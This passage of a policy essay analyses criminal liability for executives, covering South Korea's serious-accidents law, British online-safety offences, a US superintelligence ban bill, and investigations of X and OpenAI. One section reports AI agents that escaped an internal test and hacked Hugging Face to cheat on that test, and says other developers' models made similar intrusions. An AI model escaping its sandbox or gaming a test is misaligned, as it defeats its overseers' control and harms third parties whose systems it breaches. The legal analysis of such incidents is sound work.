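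A district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison. An appeals court cut this to four, and the Supreme Court upheld that sentence in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). Park's son, who ran operations, received seven years, mostly for his own negligence and breaches of another safety law. The appeals court shortened Park's sentence largely because it would not punish him for breaching a duty the law did not clearly state. The regulations required emergency exits for certain buildings but did not clearly require one on every floor, according to Asia Economy's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*.

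*대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) sets out two other points the Supreme Court settled that matter beyond this case. First, responsibility depends on a person's actual power over staff and budgets, not their title, so appointing a head of safety does not protect a chief executive in areas where only the chief executive can make the final decision. Second, written procedures don't count if they ignore the specific danger, which at Aricell was lithium that can explode. Companies had been hiring safety chiefs and writing procedures partly to protect the boss, so both points weaken a common defence.

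### Mostly suspended sentences

By August 2024, courts had ruled on 22 cases and convicted in all of them. Acquittals have since become more common. The table gives first-instance results up to June 2026, from court records that a legislator obtained and 장 (2026) reported in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*.

| Outcome | Defendants, including companies |
|---|---|
| Prison, served | 9 |
| Prison, suspended | 98 |
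| Fine | 75 |
| Acquittal | 16 |
| Not broken down | 30 |
| Total | 228 |

Only five of the 16 district courts that had heard such cases had sent anyone to prison. Of the 85 managers whose cases were final, three were serving or had served prison terms, and 77 had received suspended prison terms. The average company fine was 98 million won (about $74,000), or 2% of the maximum.

Deaths continued at about 600 a year by the labour ministry's count, so roughly one prison term was served for every 300 deaths. The act did not apply to many of these deaths, and some involved no breach of duty. Cases also move slowly. The National Assembly's research service reported in 2025 that investigators had not finished 73% of the 1,252 cases they had opened. But even if only one death in three should have led to a prosecution, the chance of prison in those cases would be about 1%.

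Prosecutors have struggled most with people at the top of large companies. A Sampyo group quarry collapsed two days after the act took effect, and prosecutors charged the group's chairman, Jeong Do-won. A court acquitted him in February 2026 because a separate chief executive ran safety and its budget, and there was no proof that he had ordered the dangerous digging method. Prosecutors appealed. According to Asia Economy's *Half of the Convictions Under the Serious Accident Punishment Act*, more than half of the companies convicted in the first 31 months had fewer than 50 employees, and they tended to hire local lawyers rather than large firms. Small companies also have fewer managers between the owner and the work that led to the accident.

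Two rulings from November 2026 show the range of outcomes. After repeated deaths at a steel plant, the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel and the former plant manager each received a two-year sentence, suspended for three years (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*). After a towing vehicle's wheel crushed a mechanic in Incheon, a court acquitted the chief executive but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and the crew leader, which is the outcome the act was meant to prevent (서울신문, 2026, *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄*).

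### Whether fewer workers have died

The best evidence comes from Park, Woo and Lee, who used the two-year gap before the act reached small businesses. They compared changes in accident rates at covered and uncovered businesses from 2017 to 2023, a method called difference-in-differences. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease fell in construction, though one significant result among several could be chance.

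This study could have missed a real effect. It covers only two years of enforcement, when almost no chief executive had gone to prison. The law also partly affected the comparison group, because large companies owed duties to the employees of small contractors working on their sites. Some small businesses may also have prepared early. A large, immediate effect on deaths would probably still have shown up, so the law most likely had little or no effect on deaths in those years.

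Raw totals are less informative. The ministry, which leaves out some of the deaths in Kang's figures, counted 644 deaths in 2022 and 598 in 2023. An official quoted in *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* said that workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the act did not yet cover, had driven the fall. Covered workplaces had 12 fewer deaths. The death rate had already fallen from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, so some further decline was likely even without the act.

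Construction, the most dangerous large industry, has also shrunk. Building starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, so Bizhankook warns against crediting the act with the fall in construction deaths. In the first quarter of 2026, total workplace deaths fell by 17.5% to 113, but deaths in manufacturing rose by 79% (Kim, 2026, *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*). Single quarters vary a lot, but these figures don't suggest that the threat of punishing chief executives transformed factory safety.

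### What companies and legislators did next

Companies did respond to the law. A survey described in Choi's *One Year Since Implementation* found that the share of companies able to deal with its requirements rose from 31% to 61% in the first year. By 2026 safety budgets were growing faster than research budgets, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). Employers also advertised many more jobs for safety managers, but in 2022 the number of people in those jobs did not measurably rise, probably because there were too few qualified candidates.

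Some of the effort went into paperwork, and safety staff complained as early as 2022 about preparing "bulletproof documents" for the boss. A study by Kyunghyun Kim and Sungmin Seo, reported by Asia Economy, found that the act may discourage long-term spending on environmental and social goals. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for disappointing results. It models the chief executive and workers as players in a game and shows that harsher punishment for the executive does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control the executive has over what workers do.

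In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines that would set a normal range of 18 months to four years in prison after a death, with up to 15 years in the worst cases. It has not said when it will adopt them. Two legislative proposals from early 2026 would put more weight on prevention, making more of the system conduct-based. One would strengthen the role of the worker representatives who check sites (Financial News, 2026). *South Korea proposes amendments to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* (Aoki, 2026) describes the other, which would require companies to submit the results of their own safety inspections and is aimed particularly at workplaces that have had a serious accident.

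### Whether it is fair to punish someone who didn't know

A rule that does not require knowledge prevents executives from escaping liability by not asking about problems. It also suits large companies, since the head of a chain with 36,000 employees does not personally manage conditions in its warehouses. The Supreme Court added in Park's case that executives choose these jobs, and that the public may expect vigilance from people whose products it eats.

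The objection is that prison is supposed to express blame, and someone who did everything a sensible person could do deserves none. *중대재해처벌법의 위헌 여부 검토* (이, 2023) examines similar objections to the Korean act, including whether it punishes without fault and whether its duties are clear enough. Leaving fairness to "the good sense of prosecutors" also gives them great power, because they can choose among many technically guilty people. That would matter in the AI industry, which has a few famous chief executives and many political enemies.

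The fairness problem is smaller in practice than in theory, because the people who went to prison had mostly ignored warnings. Quality Egg had rodents and false records, and Aricell had four earlier explosions or fires. But if prosecutors only pursue careless executives, the law could require negligence, as the British reasonable-steps test does. That would weaken deterrence very little, since an executive who avoids asking questions is usually negligent, and it would give careful executives a defence they can rely on. Strict liability's one real advantage is that prosecutors don't have to argue about what a reasonable executive would have done. In AI, where there are few other executives to compare with, that argument could be long and hard to win.

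### The same rules for an AI developer's chief executive

Suppose an American law made it an offence to release a model that gives a novice working instructions for making a dangerous virus, and three chief executives released such models. One had read the testers' warning and ignored it, one had never opened it, and one had run every known test and found nothing. All three would be criminally liable under the doctrine from Park's case, whereas perjury law, under a certificate like SB 1047's, would clearly apply only to the first.

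Catching the executive who never opened the warning is a clear improvement, but careful executives are harder to treat fairly. The impossibility defence, which excuses officers who were powerless to prevent an offence, works badly for AI. Under a strict reading, a chief executive is never powerless, because they can always choose not to release the model. Courts avoid this absurdity with food because there are known ways to sell clean eggs, but nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that no attacker can get round. A generous reading would let almost every developer plead that perfect safety was impossible.

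The doctrine would work better with an offence that an inspector can see, as inspectors could see the rodents in Park's warehouse. Examples are releasing a model before finishing the tests in the company's published framework, or leaving the model's files on unsecured machines. The chief executive would then be liable even if a subordinate had hidden the unfinished tests, and would have good reason to have people outside the testing team check. But the FDA could prosecute Park because its inspectors had spent 12 days in his warehouse, and nobody has comparable powers to inspect AI developers.

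Sentences would also have to be longer. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be bad enough that the executive would pay $250 million to avoid it. Three months in prison is probably not that bad for most people, though the damage to their reputation might add a lot to the penalty. A ban like the one on the OxyContin executives would make it more severe.

The Korean act would fit less well. It covers deaths from defective products, but it defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which includes a robot but probably not a chatbot. The larger weakness is that its criminal penalties apply only after someone has died or several people have been seriously hurt, so they would do little to prevent a rare catastrophe. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the breach led to the deaths. In the Aricell case, an appeals court accepted that the company had no criteria for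 evaluating its safety managers but found no proof that this had contributed to the fire. It would be much harder to prove that an AI company's small testing budget had helped a terrorist make a virus.

One part of the Korean law worth copying is the duty to prevent recurrence, which suits AI because near misses are already happening. Under such a duty, Anthropic's chief executive would have to show what the company changed after one of its models first got out of a test environment. A legislature could punish a failure to do so without waiting for a death.

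South Korea's Supreme Court looks at who holds final power over staff and budgets. Without this test, a founder could avoid liability by appointing a salaried chief executive, becoming chairman and keeping control of the money. Sampyo's chairman escaped conviction partly because someone else ran safety. An AI law would need to reach a chairman who decides how much computing power the safety team gets, even if another person formally approves the allocation.

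## Criminal offences aimed at technology and AI executives

Laws about food and factories fit AI companies badly, and legislators have begun to write offences for the people who run technology companies. Britain already has such offences for managers of online platforms. In the United States, a September 2026 bill would imprison people for building AI that is too capable. Prosecutors in Paris and Florida are investigating AI companies under ordinary criminal law.

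### British managers who defy the regulator

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In two situations, managers can also go to prison for up to two years.

The first offence concerns information that Ofcom demands from a company. Ofcom can make the company name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer. If the company withholds the information or lies, and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager is also guilty. British regulators apply the same test to senior bankers, but the penalty for them is a fine rather than prison.

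The second concerns children. Ofcom can rule that a company has broken certain child-safety duties and order it to comply. A company that disobeys without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, and so does an officer who agreed to the disobedience, knowingly let it happen or caused it by neglect.

Both offences punish a manager for defying a written demand, not for the harm a child suffered. A manager can therefore hardly plead ignorance, and nobody goes to prison for a breach they could not have known about. The weakness is that a first breach carries no personal risk. That is acceptable for continuing harms, such as a site leaving abusive images online for months. An offence of this kind would do little about a dangerous AI model unless the regulator spotted the danger and issued an order before the disaster.

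The threat is also weaker against people who live abroad. 4chan, an American message board, refused to answer Ofcom's demands for information, which is close to what the first offence describes. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, but 4chan's lawyer had already said that the site would not pay.

The House of Commons went further on 14 April 2026, when it voted on amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. MPs backed a duty to remove within 48 hours any intimate images shared without consent, and criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove them (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). They rejected proposals to criminalize the developers of harmful AI chatbots. The bill then returned to the House of Lords and became law on 29 April.

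The two votes may reflect how easy each offence would be to prove. A court can check whether an image was still online after 48 hours. Deciding whether a chatbot is harmful is much harder, since the same system might help a million people and encourage one to hurt himself. Parliament could still write a workable offence for chatbots by basing it on a duty a court can check, such as reporting to a regulator every suicide that a family links to the product.

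The Crime and Policing Act also expanded companies' liability for their managers' crimes. Since 29 June 2026, a company has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority (HSF Kramer, 2026). Previously, this applied only to economic crimes such as fraud. The change doesn't make any additional managers liable, but it raises the cost to a company of rewarding a manager for breaking the law. Such rewards were one of the main ways a company could cancel out the deterrent effect of penalties aimed only at the manager.

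Another British bill aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Up to 20 years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had the staff and rules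 to supervise the work. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Under Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing its legal right to exist.

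The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to enforce AI companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, recalls that Meta and OpenAI both said they would stop development if a system outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay deployment. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

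The ban covers more than executives. The text quoted in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system, even inside a company. Read literally, that includes the engineers who train the model, the investors who fund it and perhaps someone who keeps a copy at home. Prosecutors would probably start with the chief executive, who could have stopped the project.

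To convict a chief executive, prosecutors would have to prove that the system met the bill's definition and that the chief executive was at least reckless about it. The first of the definition's two branches covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks. A jury would hear experts compare the model's test results with those of people, while the defence looked for ordinary tasks at which the model still failed. The best evidence might be the industry's own claims, though executives would presumably stop making them if the bill became law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

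The second branch covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No safe experiment can demonstrate that ability, so prosecutors would rely on experts extrapolating from smaller tests. Other experts would disagree, and it is hard to see how a jury could be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors have an easier task in nuclear weapons cases, because a laboratory can identify plutonium.

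The bill makes prosecution easier by also banning any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which evaluators can measure to some extent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. An executive who read that estimate and continued development would have trouble denying that they knew of the risk, so companies that let outsiders measure their models would be giving prosecutors evidence to use against them.

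Reason objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that already exists, since its sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That seems a fair reading of the text. The sponsors may not mind, since they want development to stop now, but a court would have difficulty with it. American judges strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid, and the bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill's recklessness requirement helps somewhat, because judges tolerate vaguer wording when the defendant must have been aware of the danger.

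Prison and the corporate death penalty would deter different people. In the earlier example, a founder with $10 billion of company stock was not deterred by a threat of prison equivalent to losing $100 million. If the corporate death penalty wiped out that stock, a 20% chance of getting caught would cost the founder another $2 billion on average. The founder would then comply unless the banned system was expected to raise the company's value by more than about a quarter, which superintelligence might well do. A hired head of research with little stock would fear prison more.

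If a law attached the corporate death penalty to skipping the $5 billion precaution, the $200 billion company would expect to lose $40 billion by skipping it. That is a far bigger threat than any fine on an executive, because the company could lose everything it owns even without a disaster. But prosecutors might not dare to use it. Prosecution destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, when it had about 28,000 American employees, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. Since then, prosecutors have often preferred to settle with large companies. Imprisoning one executive lets the other employees keep their jobs, so it is the more believable threat.

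The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said that the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and that Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would first have to define it.

Other senators want liability without a ban. On 30 September, several of them, from both parties, called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse these systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Including users matters because a hospital or bank that deploys an agent carelessly can cause harm that the developer could not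 have prevented.

### Who could be charged over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue.

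A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues that no existing offence squarely fits. An AI system is not a legal person, and under American law a company can be guilty of a crime only through the acts of its employees or other human agents. The main federal hacking law requires someone to access a computer intentionally without permission. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break in, so nobody could be convicted of an offence that requires intent.

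The other kinds of offence can be compared using a similar breach at an invented developer, which avoids accusing anyone at OpenAI. An engineer warned that the test might not be properly isolated. The test manager read the warning and went ahead. The head of security, whose job included checking such tests, never asked about this one, and the chief executive had not heard of it. The table shows who might be guilty under each kind of offence.

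| Person | Intent | Recklessness | Failure to take reasonable steps | No knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test manager | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Head of security | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Chief executive | No | No | Only if nobody had set up proper checks | Yes |

The test manager would have a decent answer to a charge of recklessness. Testers have good reason to reduce a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did, because they need to know what the model can do without them. The jury would have to decide whether the developer could have learned the same thing more safely.

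Recklessness would also be much easier to prove the next time. Before July 2026, a manager could honestly have thought an escape was a theoretical problem. OpenAI has since publicly called the breach a "warning shot", and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own models. An AI manager who ignored an engineer's warning today would be in much the same position as Park, the supermarket president, after the FDA's first letter about rodents.

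The reasonable-steps offence would apply to the head of security, who did not know about the danger but should have asked. In a case like OpenAI's, the prosecutor's best evidence would probably be the two weeks the company took to notice the breach. However, the defence could point out that other leading developers had done no better. Anthropic did not notice its own intrusions until it reviewed old tests, and it blamed a misunderstanding about whether the test environments were sealed.

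The British reasonable-steps test also applies only when the company has broken a rule, and it is not clear that OpenAI broke one. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the breach.

The chief executive, who had the power to forbid such tests, would clearly be liable only under an offence that does not require knowledge. Congress would first have to make the intrusion itself an offence by the company, just as shipping contaminated food already is. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) raises the possibility of prosecuting executives whenever a system they created commits a cyberattack, and the question of whether they would then adopt stronger safety measures.

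They probably would, but they would also have a reason not to look for past breaches. Nobody made Anthropic review its old tests, and under this rule its chief executive would have been publishing evidence of his own guilt. A legislature that adopted the rule would have to reduce or waive the penalty for executives who find and report breaches, much as Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies. It might also want to treat accidents during safety tests more leniently than accidents with released products, so that companies do not test less.

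### Convicting the company instead

Slabe, a former lawyer who now researches AI liability, proposes a new offence for companies that would not require finding a guilty person. Slabe models it on a 2023 British law that makes a large organization guilty of failing to prevent fraud by someone acting for it, unless the organization proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system "knew", and that the company developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would then be convicted unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. The trial would be about the company's safeguards, and the company, which has the evidence,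 would have to produce it in public.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has suggested treating a company's AI systems like its employees, so that the company would be guilty of whatever they did for its benefit. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were, and that a court would still have to find a guilty mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be hard to prove, and a company may do enormous damage the first time.

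Slabe's offence would cover the Hugging Face breach if the threshold of harm were low enough, even though nobody meant the agents to break in and no single manager knew about the danger. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation under a supervised safety programme, neither of which a damages award can do. These orders work even if the company could never pay for the harm it might cause, so they are more useful than another fine against the largest risks.

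The offence would still be harm-based, which makes it a weak deterrent against rare catastrophes. Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the law would change how companies behave anyway. British companies wrote new procedures after similar laws on bribery and tax evasion, but it's harder to say how much bribery and evasion have fallen.

The offence would also do little to the executives personally. Slabe argues that a corporate conviction harms their careers and reputations. That is true of a hired manager, but a founder who controls the votes can keep the job after a conviction. The alternative is to prosecute officers themselves, as Australia can under the workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe led the introduction of, which carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence kills a worker. An AI law could apply Slabe's offence to the company and a negligence offence to the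 officer who decided on the safeguards.

### The argument over jailing executives

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed personal penalties for AI executives in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would treat building highly capable, general and autonomous AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives, and make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of weaker or more limited systems would face less liability, which would give companies a reason to build those instead.

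Under this approach, personal liability supplements the company's strict liability. Strict liability would deter the company from the most dangerous projects, and the threat to executives would matter mainly when the company could not pay. But gross negligence is a demanding standard. In the hypothetical breach, the test manager's conduct might qualify as grossly negligent, while the head of security's might not.

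Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In Tsetis (2026), *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, he writes that being legally responsible for a product people swallowed kept him awake at night, and that this was a good thing. He argues that a company can use a safety checklist to see what to test, but personal liability makes its leader worry about what is missing from the list and gives them a reason to make sure bad news reaches them.

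One founder's memory is weak evidence, and a supplement maker can test its product far more thoroughly than an AI company can. Still, Tsetis would lose money if liability ruined the AI companies he has invested in, so his support for it counts for more than a rival's would. His reasoning also agrees with the evidence from New England's bank presidents.

Tsetis would punish only leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Executives could be punished for underfunding even if they didn't know about any particular danger. South Korea's law already includes a similar duty to provide enough staff and money for safety.

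The economist Dean Baker's *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (Common Dreams, 2026) accuses the industry's leaders of endangering other people for profit and calls for severe consequences "if they mess up". His comparison supports a stricter rule, because police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anybody, and do so often enough to affect behaviour. A law that punished AI executives only after they caused harm would lose that advantage. But drink-driving law works because a breath test measures a driver's alcohol level, and AI safety has no comparable test yet.

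Reason's main complaint about the Sanders bill is similarly that it punishes people for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. As a general principle, this would also count against existing laws that punish people for possessing explosives or selling untested drugs. The complaint is stronger when nobody can say which systems are dangerous, since a researcher could then face prison because a prosecutor found one expert more convincing than another.

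Critics also worry that criminal liability could punish people who were careful. Slabe supports criminal liability for companies but opposes making it strict. American courts mostly reserve strict criminal liability for minor regulatory offences, and convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express. Strict liability might also deter useful work. Slabe contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which has one narrow purpose, so discouraging some of it does society little harm.

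Civil-liberties groups also objected that the Online Safety Act would lead platforms to remove lawful posts to protect themselves. The threat of prison for managers makes this worse, because a manager gains nothing from leaving up a post that might be illegal. The objection is weak for intimate images, where removing a few too many does little harm. It would be much stronger for chatbots, whose developers might stop them from discussing suicide, drugs or illness at all, even with people who need the information.

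### Investigations in Paris and Florida

Prosecutors have opened at least two criminal investigations into AI companies, one of which names executives. French prosecutors began that one in January 2025 as an inquiry into whether Elon Musk's social network, X, had manipulated its algorithm. They extended it to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, after Grok generated posts questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz and then many sexualized images of real people, including children. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April 2026, and Musk did not appear.

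In May the Paris prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the French step before a possible trial. Judges can do this by issuing a warrant if the person does not come, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, and distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk has called the case a "political attack". The judges had apparently not acted by late August, because the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for the formal investigation in a forthcoming book (Noude, 2026, *Elon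 Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

The prosecutors summoned Musk as the manager of X "de facto and de jure", in practice as well as in law. This resembles the South Korean test of who really holds power. The prosecutors did not need a special AI offence because French law already bans the images. Relying on existing law works when a model's output is itself illegal, but it would not work for a model that gives someone accurate instructions for making a virus, unless a separate law covered the instructions.

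French investigators have previously brought preliminary charges against Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, for allegedly allowing crime on it, including drug trafficking and the sharing of child abuse images (Fortune, 2026). About a month after his arrest in August 2024, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The timing suggests that the arrest influenced the company, though Telegram was also under pressure from several governments. The police could arrest Durov because he had flown to France, whereas Musk can stay out of the country.

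In 2010 an Italian court gave three Google executives suspended prison sentences over a user-uploaded video of teenagers bullying a disabled boy. An appeals court acquitted all three in 2012.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. It concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and injured six. Uthmeier says ChatGPT gave the suspect advice before the attack, and prosecutors are considering whether this amounts to aiding the crime. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was not responsible.

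Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier is considering charges against OpenAI as a corporation, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). But his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) shows that the state has also demanded charts identifying OpenAI's executives and senior managers on three dates. The charts would help investigators find out who was responsible for ChatGPT's safeguards and what they knew.

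Prosecutors would face the same problem as in the Hugging Face breach, because aiding a crime requires intent to help. Florida's manslaughter law offers another route, since it covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, meaning reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would need to find a manager who knew that ChatGPT was giving people this kind of advice and did not change it. They would also have to persuade a jury that the manager's inaction caused the deaths, even though a gunman chose to fire.

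## Defensive compliance: when liability changes the paperwork more than the risk

Defensive compliance is effort that protects individuals from blame but does little to reduce the risk itself. An executive who reads that Florida has demanded charts of OpenAI's managers might make their own company's chatbot safer, or might only make sure that nothing in the company's files implicates them. Most compliance work offers some protection from blame and some reduction in risk, so a law that produces a lot of paperwork can still make the public safer if the extra care outweighs executives' efforts to protect themselves.

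### Five ways to avoid blame

The most familiar form of defensive compliance is writing documents for a future legal defence. In the earlier example, an executive who skips a required precaution expects to lose $100 million from punishment and gain $50 million from the extra speed. Suppose the executive has lawyers assemble minutes, risk assessments and supplier letters that halve the chance of punishment. The expected loss falls to $50 million, and skipping the precaution becomes as attractive as taking it. If a careless executive can produce such documents as easily as a careful one, they can cancel the extra care that liability encourages. They do much less damage if only a careful executive could have them, as with good test results from an independent laboratory.

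Executives can also avoid knowledge, for example by taking briefings over the phone or never commissioning a test. This helps them when prosecutors must prove knowledge or recklessness. Avoiding knowledge does the most harm at fairly conscientious companies, where managers would have fixed the problem if someone had written it down, and little harm at companies that would have ignored the warning.

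Executives can also respond to liability by passing the blame to a subordinate or a compliance officer. Noon (2026), in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, expects regulators and courts investigating an AI failure to ask who raised the risk and who signed it off, a trail that in most organisations "runs straight through compliance and risk". Shifting the blame cancels the gain in care if the person blamed cannot stop a release and the person who can stop it now has less to fear. But if the head of safety receives a veto along with the blame, the risk may fall, because the decision moves to someone with less to gain from an early launch.

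Some executives will refuse useful but risky work, and at an AI company that could be what the public needs. The launch in the earlier example, with an expected $3 billion of profit and $20 billion of harm, should be cancelled whatever the executive's motive. Refusal does harm when the work would have prevented more damage than it risked, as with testing whether a model can help make a virus, or when someone less careful does the work instead.

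Finally, liability may lead capable people to turn down executive jobs. This would cancel the gain in care only if their replacements were so much less competent, or so much more willing to take risks, that the company became more dangerous despite the threat of liability.

The best evidence on refusals comes from India, which made independent directors personally liable for corporate wrongdoing. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, by Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), found that the change deterred people from serving on boards, especially at companies with high legal risk and low pay for directors. Directors with relevant expertise were more likely to leave, which cut the value of their companies by 1.16%. For a $200 billion AI company, the same percentage would be $2.3 billion. The $5 billion precaution cuts expected harm to outsiders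 by $10 billion, so a law that secured it would still be worthwhile despite the loss of directors. But share prices do not measure how well a board handles a catastrophic risk, and outside directors can give up a part-time seat more easily than a chief executive can leave a career.

American evidence suggests the same. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* studied a 1999 appeals court ruling that made it harder for investors to bring securities suits. Companies that benefited from the ruling then recruited better independent directors, though only among some kinds of candidate.

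### What doctors do when patients can sue

Researchers have measured defensive behaviour best in medicine, where they can compare millions of patients. Defensive medicine means ordering unnecessary tests, or avoiding risky patients and procedures, to reduce the chance of a lawsuit. When Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania, 93% said they practised it, according to KevinMD's *Over 90 percent of physicians admit to practicing defensive medicine* (2005). Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had used a scan the patient didn't clinically need. In the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice, for instance by giving up procedures prone to complications.

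Doctors who dislike lawsuits have a reason to exaggerate in such a survey. The American military's health system provides a better test. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families and retired personnel can, and every patient can sue over treatment at a civilian facility. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups and also used base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. The study used the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to NBER's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Patients who could not sue had about 5% lower hospital spending and 22% less diagnostic testing. The study found no evidence that they died sooner or returned to hospital more often, though Frakes and Gruber did not consider this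 conclusive.

Defensive medicine is therefore common but fairly small, and the extra 5% seems to have improved health little. Military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to be salaried, and their active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, so the figure could differ elsewhere.

Other studies mostly agree that the threat of lawsuits does little for patients. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Outside obstetrics, 15 of 20 studies of deaths found no link with liability risk, and none of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review pooled studies of legal changes with studies of other measures, such as claims and insurance premiums, which could hide a real effect.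 It also objected that doctors know little about their own liability risk.

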